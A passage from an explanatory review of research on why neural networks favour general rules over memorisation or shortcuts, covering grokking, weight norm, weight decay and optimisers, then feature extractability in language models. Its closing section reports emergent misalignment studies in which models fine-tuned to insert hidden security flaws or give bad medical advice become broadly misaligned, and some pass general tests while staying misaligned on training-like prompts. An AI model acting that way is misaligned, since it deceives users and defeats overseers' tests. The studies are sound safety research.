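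Variation between seeds complicates the comparison. Among the generalising networks, a larger norm appeared to give larger logits only when the researchers compared runs with the same seed. They suspect that different seeds lead to different frequencies, some more efficient than others. The most efficient memorising networks needed less norm than some generalising ones. The results show that the norm needed for the general rule falls relative to that needed for memorising as the amount of data grows, but they do not give the minimum norm of either.

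*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) gives a proof for a simpler network, with one hidden layer of units that square their input, trained on every possible pair. If there are enough units (448 for modulus 113), any solution with the largest possible margin for the size of its weights has each unit tuned to a single frequency, as in the clock algorithm. This settles the comparison for the full table of sums, but not for the smaller training sets on which grokking occurs.

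### The critical dataset size

Only memorising needs a larger norm as the dataset grows, so the two solutions should have equal norms at some dataset size. If the general rule needs a squared norm of 100 and memorising needs 0.05 per example, they are equal at 2,000 examples. Varma and colleagues call this the critical dataset size. Below it, memorising needs the smaller norm, so weight decay should favour it.

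They predicted from this that a network that has grokked should go back to memorising if it continues training on a small enough part of its data, even though its general rule still fits every remaining example. They call this ungrokking. To test it, they trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until they generalised perfectly, then continued training on small subsets. Test accuracy stayed high on the larger subsets and dropped to nearly zero on the smaller ones, with a sharp transition in between.

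The strength of weight decay should not affect where the transition occurs, because it multiplies both squared norms by the same factor. The measured curves for different strengths almost coincided. Ungrokking also occurred on nine other tasks, and for most of them the transition did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

Ungrokking is stronger evidence for the efficiency account than grokking itself. Slower learning of the general rule could explain grokking, but not why a network loses the rule after learning it. Networks often forget old skills when they train on new examples, but here the researchers only removed examples.

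Near the critical size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture of them. Varma and colleagues looked for this in 200 runs, with 10 seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 examples. At least 6 runs ended in what they call semi-grokking, a late rise to middling test accuracy (83% in one case). Many others paused at middling accuracy before generalising fully. One run with 1,532 examples stayed at about 55% for 10 million passes through the data. Then its norm dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100%, perhaps because training had found a more efficient generalising circuit.

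The critical size also depends on how training starts. One semi-grokking run reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 training examples, while ungrokking runs reached the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. If the minimum norms alone decided the outcome, these sizes should be the same. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, since the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network learns.

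### Grokking without weight decay

The main objection is that networks can grok without weight decay. Varma and colleagues call the reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation.

Weight decay usually helps networks grok, up to a point. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) trained networks on modular addition and multiplication together. They took about 13,000 steps to grok addition with a weight decay of 1.0 and 98,000 with 0.1, and never grokked it without weight decay. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained networks of about 12,000 weights on addition modulo 10. There, 20% of runs grokked without weight decay, 90% with 0.1, and none with 1.0, which was strong enough to prevent learning. The best strength depends heavily on the set-up. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that 0.001 was best for a plain network trained with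 SGD and 5.0 for a transformer trained with AdamW.

Prieto and colleagues trace many of the failures without weight decay to rounding errors. As a network that fits its training set keeps scaling up its logits, the correct logit can end up roughly 16 above all the others. 32-bit arithmetic then rounds away the other answers' contributions, so the loss on that example becomes exactly zero. The correct answer no longer produces a gradient, and learning stalls. When the researchers replaced the exponential function in the loss with one that grows more slowly, networks grokked without any regularisation, while their weight norms rose substantially.

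The efficiency account compares norms at equal output, and these networks' logits were growing too, so a rising norm does not by itself contradict it. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent favours efficient circuits even without weight decay, and that weight decay adds to this effect. This would explain why grokking slows as weight decay weakens but does not always disappear. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues supports this idea for linear classifiers.

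A network that Mehendale and Chopra trained with squared error is harder to explain this way, because its outputs had fixed targets and could not keep growing. It grokked after about 12,700 steps without weight decay and 13,400 with a weight decay of 0.1. At a weight decay of 0.01, its weights went on growing long after it had generalised. Weight decay is therefore very unlikely to have caused the switch to generalising. But the experiment does not establish which solution needed less norm, because it did not compare a memorising and a generalising network on the same labels at equal loss.

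*When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) also rejects the explanation based on weight decay and falling norms. It trained networks to imitate the output probabilities of another network that had already grokked addition with a different modulus. These networks generalised from 20% of the pairs, even without weight decay and with rising norms. Networks trained without imitation did not generalise within 30,000 iterations. But 20% of the pairs for the modulus used, 107, is about 2,290, and Varma and colleagues put the critical size for modulus 113 below 1,500. So the general rule may already have been the more efficient solution, and imitation may only have let training find it sooner.

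Other penalties can also produce grokking. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) penalised either the sum of the weights' absolute values (the L1 norm) or the nuclear norm, which favours matrices with few independent directions. Networks grokked modular addition under both penalties, and under the L1 penalty their L2 norm rose as they generalised. The researchers also prove, under certain assumptions, that the delay before generalisation is inversely proportional to the step size times the penalty strength. In a linear problem whose true weights were mostly zero, the L1 penalty led to the general solution and the L2 penalty did not. A penalty favours a general rule only if the rule can be implemented with a low value of the penalised norm.

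Weight decay may also help a network keep a general rule. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks that grokked without weight decay and later lost their test accuracy. With a weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy stayed stable.

Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence for the norm account in *Grokking Can Be Steered*. They trained networks with several learning rules, including some that do not follow the true gradient, and measured only the part of the norm in directions that do not affect the training outputs. Weight decay can remove this part without increasing the loss. Its final average was between 5.3 and 8.5 under the rules that led to grokking, and between 26 and 135 under those that led only to memorisation. But among runs with the same rule, it did not predict which would grok.

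The evidence as a whole supports weight decay as one cause of the switch to a general rule, and often an important one. Varma and colleagues describe norm as one constraint among several. For example, a network also has limited room for intermediate results, and its circuits can interfere with one another.

### Compression during grokking

Description length follows a similar pattern to norm. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on four operations modulo 113 and measured how far they could compress the weights. They rounded the weights and simplified the weight matrices as much as they could while keeping the loss within a fixed tolerance, then compressed the result with an ordinary file-compression program. The compressed size rose while the networks memorised and fell as they generalised. Without regularisation, the compressed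 size stayed large and the networks never generalised.

DeMoss and colleagues argue that norm alone is an insufficient measure, because weight decay limits the size of the weights but not the fine detail they can store. Their own measure depends on how the weights are compressed. When they compressed the weights only by rounding, the measure showed no rise and fall for addition and subtraction in networks trained with weight decay.

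A network can have a shorter description after grokking without that having caused the grokking. Mehendale and Chopra tracked the effective rank of a weight matrix, roughly the number of independent directions it uses. In their transformers, it fell fastest about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%. In other runs, they limited the rank of the matrix that encodes the input numbers from the start of training. The final solution needs only about 8 directions in this matrix, and the limits ranged from 8 to 32, yet 15 of the 20 limited runs failed to grok. In these networks, low rank seems to result from learning the general rule, and imposing it early made the rule harder to find.

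### When the rival does not grow with the data

Memorising is an unusually inefficient alternative to a general rule on large datasets, because the weight norm it needs grows with the number of examples. A shortcut rule need not have this problem, since a classifier that relies on the background handles each new cow on grass without extra norm, just as one that relies on the animal does. Varma and colleagues also point out that their explanation assumes general circuits are efficient but slow to learn and memorising circuits are inefficient but fast to learn, with nothing in between. A shortcut, however, can be both efficient and fast to learn.

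Suppose again that the intended rule needs a squared norm of 100, and that a shortcut needs 20, plus 0.05 for each exception it has to memorise. If 1% of the examples are exceptions to the shortcut, the two solutions have equal norms at 160,000 examples, compared with 2,000 when the alternative to the intended rule was pure memorising. If the intended rule has just as many exceptions, or if neither rule has any, the shortcut's squared norm stays 80 lower however much data there is.

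## What happens to shortcut use in image classifiers when weight decay or the optimiser changes?

In Varma and colleagues' account of grokking, weight decay slowly replaces memorisation with a general rule that needs a smaller weight norm. Truong and Truong (2026) extend this account to image classifiers in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*. They argue that a shortcut solution also has a larger norm than the intended one, so a network with enough weight decay should use the shortcut first and abandon it later. Their data mostly do not support this argument.

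### A proposed law for leaving shortcuts

Let V_S be the squared norm of the shortcut solution and V_I that of the intended solution. Each training step replaces w by w − η(∇L + 2λw). Once the shortcut fits the data, the gradient ∇L is close to zero and only the decay remains, which multiplies the squared norm by (1 − 2ηλ)² at every step. It therefore falls from V_S to V_I after about

ln(V_S/V_I)/(4ηλ) steps.

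With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, this is about 2,700 steps if V_S is 3 times V_I, and about 9,000 steps if it is 37 times V_I. Truong and Truong predict that the network keeps the shortcut under weak decay, switches after a delay under intermediate decay, and fails to learn under strong decay.

The calculation gives the time the norm takes to fall, which may differ from the time the network takes to change its rule. Shrinking all the weights of a ReLU network without biases by the same factor makes it less confident but doesn't change its predicted labels, so it still uses the shortcut. To reach the intended solution, training also needs a path along which the loss stays low, and the law assumes that one exists.

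Truong and Truong expect the shortcut to have the larger norm because it relies on large weights for a few inputs, such as the pixels of a coloured border. The intended solution can spread smaller weights over many features. But this argument applies better to the largest single weight than to the norm. Suppose a linear classifier uses a signal whose input values form a vector of length 2.5. A margin of 1 requires weights with a norm of 1/2.5 = 0.4, whether the signal occupies 4 inputs or 196. The largest weight, however, is 0.2 with 4 inputs and 0.03 with 196.

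They also reverse the order elsewhere in the paper, assuming that the shortcut has the smaller norm both when they explain why training reaches it first and when they discuss large language models. The logarithm is then negative, and weight decay does not push the network away from the shortcut.

The law does better in modular arithmetic. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used it to predict the delay before grokking, with an average error of 34.6% over 60 runs. However, *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) fixed the norm during training and found that networks grokked at every norm tested, although the norm strongly affected how long they took. So even in modular arithmetic, a network does not seem to need to reach a particular norm before it generalises.

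### The coloured-border experiment

For their main test, Truong and Truong gave each CIFAR-10 class its own border colour. The border matched the class on 95% of the training pictures and had a random wrong colour on the rest. They trained a six-layer convolutional network with AdamW for 200 passes through the data, then tested it on pictures without borders.

| Weight decay λ | Squared norm during training | Accuracy without borders |
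|---|---|---|
| 0.001–0.01 | grows to 5,000–14,000 | 58–69% |
| 0.05–0.3 | peaks, then falls by up to 21.6% | 55–58% |
| 0.5–1.0 | falls by 42–64% | 26–44% |

Accuracy without borders is lower in the second row than in the first, which is the opposite of what should happen if intermediate decay moved networks from using the border to using the object. A figure caption in the paper, however, places the peak at intermediate decay. The table also does not show that decay increases shortcut use, because the networks had different training losses, and one trained with strong decay may have learned less about both the border and the object.

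The predicted timing was also wrong. The delay should have been inversely proportional to λ, but Truong and Truong acknowledge that it was not. They suggest that the law holds only under "clean norm separation", which requires the switch between rules to be sharp and to follow the norm closely. This makes the law difficult to use for prediction, because one can check the condition only by observing the switch.

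In a second set of runs, Truong and Truong kept λ at 0.1 and varied how often the border matched the class. Accuracy without borders was 78.2% when the border matched half the time, 74.8% at 80%, 58.5% at 95% and 10.2% at 100%. Guessing would give the last figure. They describe the 100% run as a negative control, but it is the run that best fits their definitions, because both rules can then fit every training example. Over 200 passes at this λ, decay alone would have shrunk the squared norm about 50-fold. Taken at face value, the law therefore predicts a switch to the intended solution unless the shortcut's squared norm was more than about 50 times as large.

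The linear theory of exceptions gives a simpler explanation, since a perfect shortcut has no exceptions to memorise and may therefore have the smaller norm. It may also be that once the borders had brought the loss close to zero, too little gradient remained for the network to learn about the objects. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* proves, by analysing the course of training, that the network comes to rely on the shortcut in a similar case.

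The best evidence for a useful middle range of λ comes from larger networks, with a single run for each setting. At λ = 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0, a ResNet18 without normalisation reached 60.0%, 69.8% and 49.5% accuracy on pictures without borders. With batch normalisation, it reached 73.9%, 78.1% and 74.7%. But a smaller norm did not reliably bring higher accuracy. With group normalisation, which normalises each picture separately, the squared norm fell by 67% from its peak and accuracy was only 50.5%, while with batch normalisation the squared norm fell by 66% and accuracy was 78.1%.

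Weight decay raises the effective learning rate of the batch-normalised network, which may account for part of the benefit. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that larger learning rates reduced reliance on shortcuts in a wide range of datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA. They attribute this partly to confident mistakes on examples where the shortcut fails. Under cross-entropy, these mistakes produce large gradients, which give those examples more influence on the weights.

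### Where the norm ratios come from

Truong and Truong report that shortcut solutions had between 3 and 37 times the norm of intended ones. They attribute the 37 to CIFAR-10, but the figures that give this ratio are from their CelebA experiment, where the task was to recognise smiling, with blond hair as the shortcut. The final squared norm there was 20,198 with λ = 0.001 and 546 with λ = 1.0, a ratio of 37. On Waterbirds, the corresponding values were 937 and 276, a ratio of 3.4.

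Both ratios compare a network trained with weak decay to one trained with strong decay, so they mainly show that weight decay shrinks weights. Nothing indicates that the first network used the shortcut and the second the intended feature. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 89.1% with the weakest decay, 88.0% with intermediate decay and 87.0% with the strongest, so the network with the largest norm did slightly better. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between 7.2% and 9.3% at every decay strength. Measuring the ratio described would require training two networks, one to use the shortcut and one to use the intended feature, and comparing their norms at equal loss.

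### Adam and SGD without weight decay

Truong and Truong derive their law for gradient descent with a squared-norm penalty, but they trained their networks with AdamW. The choice of optimiser can change shortcut use even without weight decay. AdamW is based on Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so all the weights change at similar speeds. Under SGD, weights with larger gradients change faster, and a strong, simple feature can remove most of the loss before the network learns a weaker one.

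Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared SGD and Adam on handwritten digits. Every 0 had a small red patch in the corner, and every 1 or 2 had a green one. When they swapped the colours at test time, a two-layer network reached 66.6% accuracy if trained with SGD and 86% if trained with Adam. They also used images of a digit above a photograph of a car or truck. The digit predicted the label 95% of the time, and the photograph always did. Accuracy on the worst group was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam. Adam also did better on the worst groups of Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets.

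Adam's advantage depends on how the inputs represent the features. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) used an artificial dataset with two input values. Adam learns a bent boundary that uses both values, while gradient descent learns a straight one. When they rotated the data by less than 6 degrees, which mixes the two values slightly, Adam also learned a straight boundary, and it was further from the best possible boundary than gradient descent's. Gradient descent's solution only rotates by the same angle as the data.

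### What AdamW's decay limits

Vasudeva and colleagues left the effect of weight decay to future work. In AdamW, decay limits the size of each weight separately. To see why, replace Adam's rescaled gradient with just its sign, so that one step becomes

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η·sign(∇L).

If the gradient keeps increasing a weight, each step adds η and the decay removes ηλw. These cancel at w = 1/λ, so the weight cannot settle above that value. With SGD and a squared-norm penalty, a weight settles where λw balances the gradient of the training loss, so it has no fixed limit, and a weight that does more to reduce the loss ends up larger.

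Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, analyse AdamW when it uses the full dataset at every step. They prove that if the weights converge, and the step sizes and running averages meet certain conditions, the final weights satisfy the first-order conditions for minimising the loss L(w) with every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay coefficient. If the loss is convex, these weights minimise it within those limits.

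This problem limits the size of each weight and does not involve the L2 norm. At λ = 20, for example, no weight can exceed 0.05. A solution with a hundred weights of 0.05 satisfies this limit and has an L2 norm of 0.5. A solution with a single weight of 0.2 has a smaller L2 norm but violates the limit, so an experimenter who compared L2 norms would predict the wrong solution.

At ordinary strengths of decay, most weights may stay well below the limit. In Truong and Truong's six-layer network at λ = 0.1, the squared norm peaked at 2,222 over about 288,000 weights, so a typical weight was about 0.09, compared with a limit of 10. Decay still shrinks the weights at every step and can change which solution training finds, but the theorem gives no reason to expect AdamW to end at the solution with the smallest L2 norm.

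### One shortcut in two forms

Treny Ortega's digit experiment separates the two kinds of limit by varying how many inputs carry a shortcut. The task was to tell 0 from 1 and 2, using 196 pixels and 196 extra inputs reserved for the shortcut. The shortcut had a total strength of 2.5, placed either on 4 of the extra inputs, where it resembled a coloured patch, or on all 196, where it resembled a faint tint. It matched the label on 95% of the training examples, and at test time Treny Ortega reversed it so that it always pointed to the wrong label.

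Treny Ortega trained the network, which had 64 ReLU units, on 3,000 pictures. Since the same λ has different effects under different optimisers, Ortega trained at many regularisation strengths and compared the results at a training loss of 0.10, about half the loss of a classifier that uses only the shortcut. Two control methods used plain SGD with a fixed limit on the weights. After each step, one pulled the weights back inside a ball, which limits their L2 norm, and the other inside a box, which limits the largest single weight. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs with the shortcut reversed.

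| Training method | Shortcut on 4 inputs | Shortcut on 196 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with squared-norm penalty | 46.9% | 46.9% |
| SGD inside a ball | 47.1% | 47.1% |
| AdamW | 76.8% | 24.0% |
| SGD inside a box | 76.4% | 20.8% |
| Adam with squared-norm penalty | 46.4% | 50.6% |

AdamW did better than SGD with the penalty when the shortcut was concentrated and worse when it was spread out. The box and ball methods, which differ only in the limit they place on the weights, showed the same reversal. Adam with a squared-norm penalty showed no clear reversal, so Adam's rescaling alone does not explain the result.

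The geometry of the constraints explains the direction of the effect. If a box constraint limits every weight to magnitude B, a hidden unit's response to a shortcut spread evenly over k inputs is at most B√k per unit of shortcut strength, which is 2B for 4 inputs and 14B for 196. The box therefore restricts a concentrated shortcut much more than a spread-out one. Inside a ball, the limit is the same for both, and any norm the network uses for the shortcut leaves less for the digit.

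A linear model with two features shows the same thing exactly. Treny Ortega spread the intended feature over four inputs and found the best classifier with weights confined to a ball and the best with weights confined to a box, sizing the ball and box so that both classifiers had the same loss. When the shortcut was reversed, the ball classifier was 91.9% accurate regardless of how many inputs the shortcut occupied. The box classifier was 94.3% accurate when the shortcut occupied one input and 50.0% accurate when it occupied four.

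Under SGD, stronger regularisation increased shortcut use, and accuracy with the shortcut reversed fell well below 50%. In Bombari and Mondelli's ridge regression, shortcut use also rises with the penalty at first. This is probably because, when the weight norm must stay small, a network reduces its training loss most by relying on a strong feature that is right on 95% of examples, and errors on the other 5% add little to the loss.

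Decay did not help AdamW either. Without decay, AdamW was 96.2% accurate on the reversed concentrated shortcut and 95.7% on the spread-out one. At λ = 20, these figures fell to 75.0% and 31.9%. These networks had different training losses, so this comparison is less controlled than the one in the table. But it suggests that AdamW led on the concentrated shortcut because its decay did less harm than the squared-norm penalty.

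### Limits of the reversal

The sign of AdamW's effect changed at a shortcut size between 9 and 25 inputs. The reversal appeared again on three new selections of digits, when the second layer was trained as well as the first, and when plain sign descent with decay replaced AdamW. When the shortcut was right only half the time, and so carried no information, every method was at least 97% accurate.

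Other changes weakened or removed this pattern. When the shortcut was twice as strong, AdamW no longer did worse on the spread-out version. When the shortcut was right 80% or 90% of the time, the gaps at a training loss of 0.10 were at most 9 points, because a network has to use more than the shortcut to reach that loss. Treny Ortega then compared the networks at half the loss of a shortcut-only classifier. AdamW was again about 36 points worse on the spread-out shortcut at both reliabilities, but its advantage on the concentrated shortcut returned only at 90%.

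The box also only partly explains AdamW's results. When Treny Ortega randomly rotated the whole input, mixing digit and shortcut, the box and the ball performed equally well, but AdamW still beat SGD with the penalty by 6 to 8 points.

The decay in these runs was also unusually strong. AdamW reached the comparison loss at around λ = 20, whereas Truong and Truong used values between 0.0001 and 1.0. In a photograph, the shortcut also has no dedicated inputs. A lake and a bird activate many of the same units after the first few layers, so how concentrated the lake is in the pixels may be a poor guide to how concentrated it is in a later layer's weights.

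### Strong penalties with reweighting

An older result seems to point the other way. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found that a strong squared-norm penalty greatly improved accuracy on the exceptions when combined with group DRO. Group DRO sorts examples into groups by label and shortcut, then minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group. The standard penalty used λ = 0.0001, and the strong one used λ = 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA.

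| Data | Penalty | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | strong | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| CelebA | standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | strong | 37.8% | 86.7% |

With the standard penalty, both training methods fitted practically every training picture, including the exceptions. Every group's loss was then close to zero, so group DRO could change little by concentrating on the group with the highest loss. The strong penalty kept the weight norm too small to memorise every picture, so both methods misclassified some of them.

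With the strong penalty, the pictures that the networks misclassified depended on the loss. The smallest Waterbirds group has 56 of the 4,795 training pictures, so getting all of them wrong lowers average accuracy by only 1.2 points. Ordinary training classified just 35.7% of its worst group correctly, even in training. Under group DRO, errors on a small group could not be averaged away like this. Its worst-group accuracy reached 97.5% in training, and most of this carried over to new pictures because the network had memorised little. This fits with Treny Ortega's finding that a tighter penalty increased shortcut use when the loss was an ordinary average.

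Which solution the penalty favours can also depend on its strength. To fit every bird picture exactly, an intended solution must memorise the blurred and half-hidden birds, and these may outnumber the birds on unusual backgrounds that a shortcut solution must memorise. The shortcut solution can then have the smaller norm when both fit the data perfectly. When λ is large, both kinds of picture are left misclassified, so the intended solution no longer needs the extra norm and can have the lower penalised loss if the groups are weighted equally.

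In their later work on model size, Sagawa and colleagues varied the penalty strength λ from 10⁻⁹ to 100 in large reweighted classifiers. Worst-group error was lowest when the penalty was strong enough to leave some training errors, while average error was lowest with almost no penalty. Tuning λ for average accuracy would therefore make the penalty too weak. In Bombari and Mondelli's regression, which had no reweighting, the same kind of tuning made the penalty too strong.

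The pattern also appears with methods other than group DRO. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) trained image classifiers with a loss that penalised them for using irrelevant parts of a picture. On its most complex dataset, independence from the shortcut rose and fell with weight decay, and depended much less on how many pictures had their irrelevant parts marked. *STaR-DRO* (2026) fine-tuned a small language model with a loss that emphasised difficult groups, and stronger regularisation narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups' losses from 0.12 to 0.08.

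But the effect of a squared-norm penalty varies with the model. Sagawa and colleagues found that increasing the penalty did not help a BERT language model judge whether one sentence follows from another. Stopping training early, another way to prevent memorisation, raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy on that task from 66.4% to 77.7%.

Regularisation may mostly affect how a network uses its features rather than which features it learns. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, retrained only the last layer of finished networks, using pictures in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. On Waterbirds, this raised the worst-group accuracy of ordinarily trained networks from 68.8% to 91.1%, while that of networks trained with group DRO went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Strong regularisation did not significantly improve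 the features on most of their datasets. Similarly, Treny Ortega could read the digit from the hidden units with at least 97% accuracy under every training method. Intended and shortcut classifiers may therefore share most of their features, and much of the difference between their weight norms could then lie in the last layer.

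## What has been measured in language models?

Developers usually pretrain a language model on a large amount of text, then fine-tune it on far fewer examples of a particular task. A solution learned in fine-tuning can therefore reuse the many features the model already represents. Researchers have measured how many bits it takes to extract a feature from a pretrained model and tested whether this number predicts which feature the model will use. For one pair of solutions, they have also compared the norm of the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights.

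### Counting the bits needed to extract a feature

Researchers test whether a model represents a property, such as whether a word is a noun, by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from the model's activations (the numbers its units output). They usually measure the probe's accuracy, which can be misleading because a probe with enough weights can memorise the answers.

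*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* demonstrates the problem on ELMo, an early pretrained language model. One probe had to predict each word's part of speech. Another had to predict a tag assigned at random to each word in the vocabulary, which it could learn only by memorising. The researchers used prequential coding to count the bits needed to send each set of tags.

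| ELMo layer | Accuracy, parts of speech | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, parts of speech | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

Layer 0 represents each word without its context. A probe can use this to look up a word's random tag but can't always tell a noun from a verb, so accuracy is higher for the random tags. Their code length is still much greater, because the probe has to learn them one word at a time. Across ten probe designs, ranking the two tasks by layer 0 accuracy gave the wrong order eight times, and ranking them by code length never did.

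A noisy-weight code gave similar lengths, which it did not do on MNIST. It also removed hidden units that the probe did not need. On layer 0, it kept 82 units for parts of speech and 351 for the random tags.

### Does extractability predict which feature a model uses?

BERT, a pretrained language model, often treats "the judge followed the lawyer" as following from "the lawyer followed the judge" once it has been fine-tuned to judge such pairs. It relies on the shortcut that the two sentences share all their words, which pointed to the right label in 90% of the relevant training examples. Yet probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that the choice depends on two things: how many exceptions to the shortcut the training data contain, and how easily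 the model can extract each feature. They measured the second by the ratio

bits to extract the shortcut / bits to extract the intended feature,

which is above 1 when the intended feature is the easier one.

Their first test used a small recurrent network, without pretraining, to classify sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was whether the number 2 appeared. They tried four intended features and counted the bits on 200,000 sequences.

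| Intended feature | Kilobits for intended feature | Kilobits for shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| The number 1 appears | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| The first two numbers are equal | 175.74 | 0.42 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 242.20 | 0.37 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 397.64 | 0.37 |

Sending 200,000 yes-or-no labels directly takes 200 kilobits, which is less than either of the last two codes. The networks trained on the early batches had overfitted and made confident mistakes on the next ones. With the first intended feature, the network made no errors once exceptions to the shortcut made up 0.1% of its training data, but with the last feature it kept making errors even when exceptions were a large part of the data.

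The second test used pretrained models and English sentences that were either grammatical or not. In one task, the intended feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the shortcut was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. For each of 20 such pairs of features, Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned models on data with between 0% and 50% exceptions, and recorded the smallest share at which a model classified the test sentences almost perfectly. The easier the intended feature was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer exceptions a model needed, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, models used it even without any exceptions, when both features fit the training labels equally well.

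The strength of the relation for a given model depends on the measure. In a later summary, Lovering and colleagues correlated the ratio with the average test score instead, and the correlation was then stronger for GPT-2 (0.73) than for T5 (0.57). They also note that they have not shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. To count the bits, they fine-tuned the whole network to detect one feature at a time, rather than training a probe on fixed activations. So their result is roughly that a model given two features uses the one it learns faster when trained on that feature alone. They did not measure how much weight norm either feature needs.

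*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. GPT-2 continued film reviews and earned reward for positive text if the prompt had the intended feature and for negative text if it did not. In one task, the intended feature was a rating above 6 out of 10 at the start of the prompt, and the shortcut was the word "review" beside it. When training contained no exceptions, the easier the intended feature was to extract relative to the shortcut, the more reward the model earned on prompts where the two features disagreed. In three tasks with progressively harder intended features, exceptions had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training data before the model earned a high reward on new exceptions.

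But a high reward on exceptions does not prove that the model has learned the intended rule. The correct response to an exception was always negative text, so a model that wrote negative text for every prompt would also score well on exceptions. This probably happened in the task with 50% exceptions, where the reward fell sharply on prompts that had both features. In most tasks, the model also did poorly on prompts that had the intended feature without the shortcut.

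*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) tested a related idea on factual knowledge. It fine-tuned models on new relations, made by randomly relabelling the answers of relations they already knew. Models generalised better when a linear probe could read the original answers from the pretrained model. The correlation stayed between 0.77 and 0.91 after controlling separately for four other explanations, including how well the model could recall the original answers. When a fine-tuned model was wrong, its mistakes tended to match the probe's. This supports the view that fine-tuning builds on whatever is easy to read from the model beforehand, although the experiments did not include a competing shortcut.

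*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) measured models after fine-tuning and found that training methods designed to stop them from using shortcuts, such as shared words, made those shortcuts easier to extract from their activations. For gender bias, however, *MultiContrievers* (2024) describes earlier work in which models from which gender was easier to extract were also more biased when classifying biographies. A feature that is easy to extract is available to the model, but the model may not use it.

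### Emergent misalignment

The comparison of norms comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on harmful examples from one narrow domain makes it behave badly in many others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to insert security flaws into code without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as praise for dictators, to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so the code alone was not enough to cause it.

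The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions but only 6% on a set of 48. Later datasets produced a clearer effect. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports misalignment in three model families and in models as small as 0.5 billion weights, and found that a single adapter of the smallest possible kind was enough to cause it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised the rate from 0% to 40.7%.

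More than one solution fits these datasets, as with photographs of cows on grass. A model can fit a set of bad medical answers by giving bad advice either only on medicine or on everything. Ordinary fine-tuning usually produces the general solution, so researchers had to construct the narrow one.

### Forcing the narrow solution

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The fine-tuned model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

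The researchers first tried to limit the misalignment to medical advice by mixing in good advice on other subjects. The model still became generally misaligned when a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. General misalignment fell to 0% only when they diluted the bad advice 1:12, but the model then also gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

A divergence penalty worked better. For each medical example, GPT-4o wrote a parallel example on another subject, such as finance, with a good and a bad answer. The model was trained to fit the bad medical advice while assigning these other answers the same probabilities as the original chat model. The resulting narrow models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

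Turner and colleagues found that a weak penalty could hide general misalignment without removing it, since the misalignment reappeared when they scaled up the fine-tuned weights. They therefore used stronger penalties, under which scaling up the weights did not bring it back.

Even a misalignment rate of 0% depends on the questions asked. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes models that pass general tests after dilution or further harmless training but are still misaligned on prompts that resemble their training data. For a narrow medical model, the hardest test would be harmful requests on other subjects, written in the style of the medical questions.

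### Comparing norm and stability

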